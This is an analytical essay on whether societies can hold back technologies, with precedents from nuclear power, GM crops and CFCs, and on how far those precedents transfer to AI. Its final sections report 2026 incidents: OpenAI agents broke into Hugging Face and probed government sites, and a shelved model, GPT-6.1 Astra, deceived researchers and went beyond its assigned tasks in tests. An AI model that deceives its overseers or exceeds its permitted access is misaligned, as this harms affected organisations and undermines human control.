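Finding the true total would be difficult even with unlimited time, because there is no natural way to divide technology into units. Grace counts nuclear energy as one entry. An engineer might count every type of reactor separately, and a drug regulator might count every compound. Any of these units would work if researchers applied it to both restrained and unrestrained technologies. Comparing a handful of broad fields that people slowed with thousands of individual products that they didn't would make restraint look far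 rarer than it is.

A single rate could also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose there were 200 tempting technologies and 20 of them offered an overwhelming advantage. People might have held back 80 of the other 180 (44%) and none of the 20. Grace would then be right to say that restraint is commonplace, and Mechanize would be right to say that it never happens when the stakes are high enough.

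### Different periods, actors and standards

The writers disagree much less than they seem to, because they ask about different lengths of time, different actors and different degrees of restraint.

| | How long must restraint last? | Who must hold back? | Is slowing enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, Maas and Harrison | Years or decades can be enough | One country, or sometimes one institution | Yes |
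| Suleyman | Indefinitely | Every society | No |
| Dafoe | Until a stronger rival applies pressure, and beyond | Any society with competitors | No |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Several decades | Most of the world, probably | Only if growth stays near its historical rate |
| Mechanize | Forever | Humanity | No |

Whether restraint looks common or rare depends heavily on the length of the period studied. If every act of restraint had a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year, about 90% would still be in place after ten years, 37% after a century and 5% after 300 years. Someone who studied the first decade would conclude that restraint usually holds, while someone who studied all three centuries would conclude that it nearly always fails, even though the yearly risk never changed. Japan's restrictions on guns likewise count as a success or a failure depending on the period considered, and further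 research on the shogunate will not settle which.

The choice of actor matters just as much, as nuclear weapons show most clearly. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Nine states have the weapons today. If each of the nine accounts for one programme, then 22 to 29 programmes, or about three quarters of the total, left no lasting arsenal. Some of those states only considered a programme, so the figure somewhat overstates their restraint, but most states that took an interest in the bomb still do not have one. Treating the whole world as one actor leaves a single case, in which the bomb was built. Mechanize and Maas both cite nuclear weapons but reach opposite conclusions, partly because Mechanize looks at the technology and Maas counts governments.

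Even if each state is likely to show restraint, it may be unlikely that all of them will. If ten states could build something and each had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 35%, assuming they decide independently. In practice, states influence one another. Grace's game with two weapon-builders shows how one state's restraint can make another's more likely when both fear the same catastrophe, but in Dafoe's mechanism, a state that goes ahead puts pressure on the rest to follow. The true figure could be well above or well below 35%, depending on which effect is stronger.

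Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the difference between slowing a technology and stopping it. Mechanize allows that people may be able to delay a transformative technology, and Erdil and Besiroglu say much the same about regulating AI. Grace claims only that people often slow valuable technologies down. These claims are compatible. Suleyman doubts that even slowing down is possible, which comes closest to the mistake Grace complained about, treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. The lists count most heavily against his position, because nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified crops in Europe both slowed down a great deal.

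Researchers would still disagree somewhat even if they all used the same terms. Dafoe expects societies to abandon restraint when it leaves them much weaker than their rivals, while Maas thinks the record of restraint is better than self-interest would predict. To test these views, researchers would need cases in which a technology promised a decisive advantage, several rivals could have built it, and all of them knew this. The lists contain very few such cases. Sweden gave up a nuclear bomb it could have built, but its leaders had come to doubt that the bomb would make the country safer. It is still unclear how long rivals can jointly hold back from a technology they all believe would be decisive. Mechanize could also count a ten-year delay as a failure even if it was all Harrison had hoped for.

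## How far the listed cases resemble AI

An agreed figure for how often people hold technologies back would still be a poor guide to AI if AI were an unusual case. Transferability is the extent to which the causes of restraint in a past case would also operate for AI. Maas and Korzekwa both had doubts about the transferability of their cases when they presented them, and conditions have since changed, though not all in the same direction.

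### The compilers' own doubts

In his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, Maas named three features that seem to have helped actors give up technologies on their own: development took a long time, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable product along the way; a single institution owned the work; and the public disliked the technology. He thought all three were absent or weaker for AI.

The first is absent in 2026. Unlike a half-finished nuclear aircraft, which earned nothing, each generation of AI models brings in revenue while companies train the next. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because heavy use of its Astra model had strained its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company in that position loses sales whenever it slows down.

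No single institution owns AI either, so no president can end it as Kennedy ended the nuclear aircraft. Universities ran both of the cancelled balloon experiments among Harrison's geoengineering cases, and he thinks universities are more sensitive to public pressure than large companies. He concludes that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when, in his view, universities dominated the research.

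Public aversion to AI seems to be growing. Siddiqui reports that the rapid release of new models has increased unease about catastrophic risks, both inside the industry and among the public. But unease is weaker than opposition, and most people in France and Greece had come to oppose GM crops by the end of the 1990s.

In his 2023 essay for AI Impacts, Korzekwa had doubts partly because he expected companies to keep more of the value from AI than anyone could keep from nuclear power or geoengineering, though he was unsure how AI compared with new drugs. He cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as evidence and put annual funding for the whole field at around $100 billion. The expected rewards are far larger. Amodei's essay of January 2026 puts the money at stake at trillions of dollars a year. Investors may be wrong about the returns, but they are clearly tempted. This is a serious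 problem for comparing AI with AI Impacts' own cases, in which the actors who held back often had little to gain.

He also worried that facilities would be hard to tell apart. People soon notice when someone starts building a nuclear power plant, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. And he doubted that a taboo among scientists, which had worked against geoengineering, could work in a field on which so many people had already staked their careers.

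Korzekwa's last worry was how much failure the world can tolerate. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a country that builds half as many halves the problem. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as strong as that on nuclear power would still be inadequate. A reader of Harrison's study made the related point that people had already used most of the technologies in it before they turned against them, and with AI that might be too late. Harrison agreed, and thought geoengineering was closer to AI in this respect. In 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems without causing a catastrophe, but this does not settle the matter, because Korzekwa was worried about more powerful systems.

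### Three obstacles at once

A commenter on Grace's 2026 post accepted that people can stop or delay some technologies but argued that AI presents three obstacles, and that no technology on Grace's list had presented all three. The first was that the danger of extinction has little political salience, no scientific consensus behind it and no concrete example that would convince newcomers. The second was that any policy that prevented superintelligence would have massive economic costs. The third was that countries would have to coordinate globally and fast.

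Grace gave few details about her entries, so the table applies this test to six better-documented cases from the other collections.

| Case | Little public concern and no consensus on the danger? | Massive economic cost? | Fast global coordination needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear closures | No, opposition was widespread | Billions of dollars a year | No |
| Europe's pause on GM crops | Partly: no consensus, but strong public opposition | Limited | No |
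| Solar geoengineering | Partly: most climate scientists were opposed | Possibly trillions a year by mid-century | Global, but not urgent |
| Covid challenge trials | Largely yes | Possibly trillions in total | No |
| CFCs | No, by the time of the 1987 treaty | No, benefits far exceeded costs | Yes |
| Sweden's nuclear bomb | No | No, stopping saved money | No |

The commenter is right that no case combines all three. Challenge trials come closest on the first two. The public did not demand this restraint, but review boards already had the power to refuse the trials. Lack of public concern may therefore matter less if an institution already has a veto when the dispute begins. AI currently has no equivalent of these boards, although Korzekwa thought the review board model was worth considering.

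CFCs are the only one of the six cases that needed fast global coordination, but other circumstances made it easier for governments to act. Harrison cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had complied.

None of the six cases had all three obstacles, so optimists about AI restraint have no precedent among them. But six cases are too few to be strong evidence that people cannot overcome all three obstacles together. Suppose each obstacle was present in a third of all cases of restraint, independently of the others. Only one case in 27 would then have all three, and there would be an 80% chance that none of the six did.

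Another commenter replied that the first obstacle amounts to a claim that the arguments about AI's dangers cannot win because they have not won yet. The history of CFCs supports this reply. Scientists proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone and discovered the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed on a treaty two years later. The same commenter thought that public awareness of the risks from AI was already fairly high and rising fast. But people can worry about AI and still vote on other issues, and scientists agree far less about AI's dangers than about climate change.

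In the same reply, the commenter distinguished between giving up future gains and damaging the existing economy. Most of the listed cases involve giving up future gains, and the commenter pointed out that nobody is proposing to take away today's language models. But a halt would also cause present losses, because companies have already committed huge sums in the expectation of better models.

### Whether AI companies are too powerful

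Mikhail Samin, the reader who corrected Harrison about GM imports, also objected that none of the technologies in Harrison's study had companies behind them willing to spend perhaps tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers had not seen any of them as uniquely important for competing with other countries. He thought AI was more like the railways.

Harrison answered that what companies could spend on lobbying is different from what they do spend. He estimated that all technology lobbying came to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, only part of it on AI. Climate lobbying cost more than £150 million a year, and American biotechnology companies had spent over $140 million between 1998 and 2003. Samin replied that technology companies had spent $957 million on lobbying in the United States in 2023, though not all of it on AI.

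The biotechnology figure is weaker evidence than Harrison suggests. Companies spent that money in the United States, where farmers went on to plant GM crops on a huge scale, while the pause happened in Europe. His German example is better evidence that large corporate interests can lose. A 2010 law extending the lives of nuclear plants offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits, and the government reversed the policy the following year. One of the companies, Vattenfall, sought €4.7 billion in compensation.

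Harrison's comparison is also three years out of date. In 2023, he valued OpenAI at about $30 billion and Anthropic at about $5 billion, and argued that individual AI developers had far less to spend than the oil giants. He conceded that AI matters more strategically than his other cases, which gives its lobbyists an argument about foreign rivals that a seed company could not use. He also noted that the most advanced AI models have no obvious substitute, whereas the makers of CFCs could profit from replacements.

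### Forecasts that rely on past restraint

Heninger uses the American nuclear standstill to argue that people should give more weight to a dull future in which AI stalls and society muddles along, though he does not estimate how likely that future is. Some critics of a long halt to AI fear that it would require a worldwide police state, or that civilisation would stagnate or collapse without AI. Heninger asks how somebody in 1978 would have reacted to the news that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. They might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship. Instead, regulators gradually made plants too expensive to build, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

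The comparison with nuclear power is a good answer to people who think halting one field must have dramatic consequences. It is less useful for judging how likely AI is to stall, because Americans could fall back on coal and gas, and other countries kept building reactors. Heninger replies that research slowed everywhere, since countries still build plants to designs from before 1970. He argues that innovation depends on a few cities with unusual advantages and does not simply move abroad when regulators suppress it. That argument applies less well to AI because both the United States and China have strong developers.

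He also thinks AI is easier to regulate in some ways, because at several stages of the supply chain only a handful of companies can do the most advanced work. Another of his reasons was that policymakers could not easily distinguish the promised benefits of AI from the hype about other technologies. That reason is weaker now that they can see what people are paying for. Most of his examples are pauses of about 50 years, which he considers useful evidence about a pause of a century but not about one of a thousand years.

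In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave restraint a probability. They estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They got this figure by splitting the question into ten steps, estimating the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplying the results.

Two of the steps concern deliberate slowing. The guesses were a 70% chance that humans would not stall the technology and a 90% chance that early AGI systems would not do so, for example by warning people of the danger. Multiplying these gives a 63% chance that neither would stall it, and so a 37% chance that at least one would prevent AI from meeting the deadline.

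Their precedents overlap heavily with Grace's list and include biological weapons, nuclear power, human cloning and the editing of inherited genes. They add the 2013 to 2017 restrictions on selling genetic tests directly to American consumers. They describe the 70% as a guess. It does not come from counting these cases, and another forecaster could look at the same examples and choose 40% or 90%.

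Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% for human restraint also depends on their 2043 deadline. They thought that if such AI arrived by then at all, it would probably be in the last few years, so even a short delay could be decisive. If they had expected it in 2030, a two-year pause would not have changed the answer. The 30% is therefore the chance of a delay past 2043, not of a lasting halt, and it would be too high for their own question if AI is advancing faster than they assumed. Restraint also contributes little to their conclusion, since removing the two restraint steps raises the total only from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

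### A few years, perhaps

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines the practical obstacles to restraint. He is fairly pessimistic about both regulation within one country and restraint between countries, but less so about regulation.

Drug and aviation regulators are a workable model for regulating AI within a country. A company would submit evidence that its next system was safe, and an independent body would decide whether the company could proceed. The regulator would not need to build any AI, and companies could keep their secrets from one another. Grace had a similar arrangement in mind when she cited the FDA.

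The same model is much harder to use between rivals. If the United States had to show an international body how its newest system worked, it would expect the body's Chinese staff to pass on what they learned, and China would fear the same of American staff. Sharing the evidence needed to approve one project could therefore speed up secret ones. A simple ban on further development would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith wants a system that can also approve safe work, partly because safety research needs it.

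Computing power is easier to control than algorithms. The most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, including ASML and TSMC, and large data centres need a lot of electricity. This reduces Korzekwa's worry that facilities would be hard to tell apart, because inspectors would at least know where to look. Better algorithms are much harder to detect, and they reduce the computing power a secret project needs.

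Carlsmith works out how quickly this could undermine a pause, using an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over three halvings, or about 27 months, to catch up with a leader that had stopped. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could take from 17 to 47 months. A pause might also slow research on algorithms, while AI systems that do such research might speed it up.

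Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, and possibly for considerably longer, but that algorithmic progress may cause a pause lasting decades to fail. Many of the listed cases of restraint have lasted longer than a few years. Nobody could secretly evade Germany's nuclear closures through a comparable advance, such as a much smaller reactor that needed far less uranium.

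The essay also questions whether rivals must race, extending Grace's game about two weapon-builders. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so you may do better to hold back too. Dafoe's argument about competition depends on falling behind being the main danger, which it may not be here. But as Carlsmith acknowledges, a government that does not believe in the risk will race whatever its rival does.

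As evidence that people can make the effort needed to restrain AI, Carlsmith cites the Allied mobilisation of 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War, an example taken from Yudkowsky and Soares. It shows what frightened governments can achieve, but the Allies were racing to defeat an enemy, while restraining AI might require a similar effort in cooperation with one.

### AI systems that organisations gave up

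Most of the listed cases concern other technologies, but organisations also abandon AI systems. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why. They sorted the reasons they found in academic papers, journalism and industry reports into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback from people with a stake in the system, technical difficulties, organisational dynamics, limited resources and the law. They then looked for these reasons in real cases. Their definition of abandonment includes withdrawing a system already in use.

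Chappidi and Singh drew their first set of cases from a public database of AI incidents. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned some kind of suspension or withdrawal. They excluded 52 of these, for example because the developer had only modified the system or had brought it back. Ethical concerns were a factor in 81 of the remaining 91 cases, most often concerns about discrimination or privacy. Organisations had deployed 77 of the 91 systems before abandoning them.

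The second set came from a survey of 28 people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. They described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Of these 17 cases, 14 involved technical difficulties, nine a lack of resources and only three ethical concerns. Many of the abandoned projects ended before deployment.

The contrast is largely due to how the cases were found. A system usually enters an incident database because somebody complained, so ethical concerns are bound to be common there. The survey was small and recruited through professional networks, but it could include projects that outsiders never heard about. Its results resemble Maas's finding that people usually drop technologies for mundane reasons. They also suggest that looking only at public controversies leads researchers to overestimate how often ethics is the cause.

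An organisation that withdraws an AI system may give a reason other than the ethical objections critics have raised. Critics worried that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, would spread misinformation, but when the university withdrew it, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Chappidi and Singh suggest that emphasising costs might persuade some organisations to give up systems that also carry ethical risks.

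Abandoned systems often return, and some are only partly abandoned. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued operating them in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest. Several survey participants expected their organisations to revisit a project when they had more time or staff. Others said their organisations had abandoned their own project but not the technology, because it was easier or cheaper to buy a similar system from someone else.

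### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

These were mostly modest systems, but in the second half of 2026 OpenAI held back some of the most advanced AI in the world. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing some of its training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as background an incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also cites early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which its own rules require special precautions. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

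OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. In one incident, agents found digital keys that gave access to data at the Department of Education but collected only public information, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. OpenAI said it would not resume until it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists the safeguards the company now uses, such as keeping models in isolated environments during research and closely monitoring the models its staff use.

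OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. People expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, however, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

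The table shows how these decisions would fare under the four compilers' rules.

| List | Training pauses | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maas | Yes as delay, but not as restraint, which he defines as indefinite | Yes, as abandonment |
| Grace | No, because the slowing was not drastic | Unlikely, because a successor soon followed |
| AI Impacts | Possibly, if harm to outsiders was the main concern | Possibly, for the same reason |
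| Harrison | Possibly, given public warnings and political pressure | Unclear |

OpenAI gave up one version of its product for safety reasons, as Grace's test requires, but it kept improving the product and slowed only slightly. It released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models in September alone, and its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

AI Impacts' rule is the hardest to apply. OpenAI could expect to earn a lot from a better model, so the temptation was real, and its agents had harmed or endangered other organisations. But an AI that deceives its users is worth less to customers, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits and new laws. OpenAI was probably protecting itself as well as others, and outsiders can't tell which concern mattered more.

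Whether the pauses meet Harrison's rule depends on whether protest mattered. Siddiqui reports that by September former researchers had published warnings that spread widely, and employees had resigned. Teknisk Ukeblad adds that politicians and technology experts were pressing developers to slow down. This evidence makes the pauses candidate cases, but both came soon after security incidents that might have led to a pause without any outside pressure.

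OpenAI decided on its own to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercial program it could apparently have sold. The four collections had no case like this. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, though agreement looked difficult. A joint pause, if it lasted, would be a much closer precedent for restraint on AI than anything on the lists.
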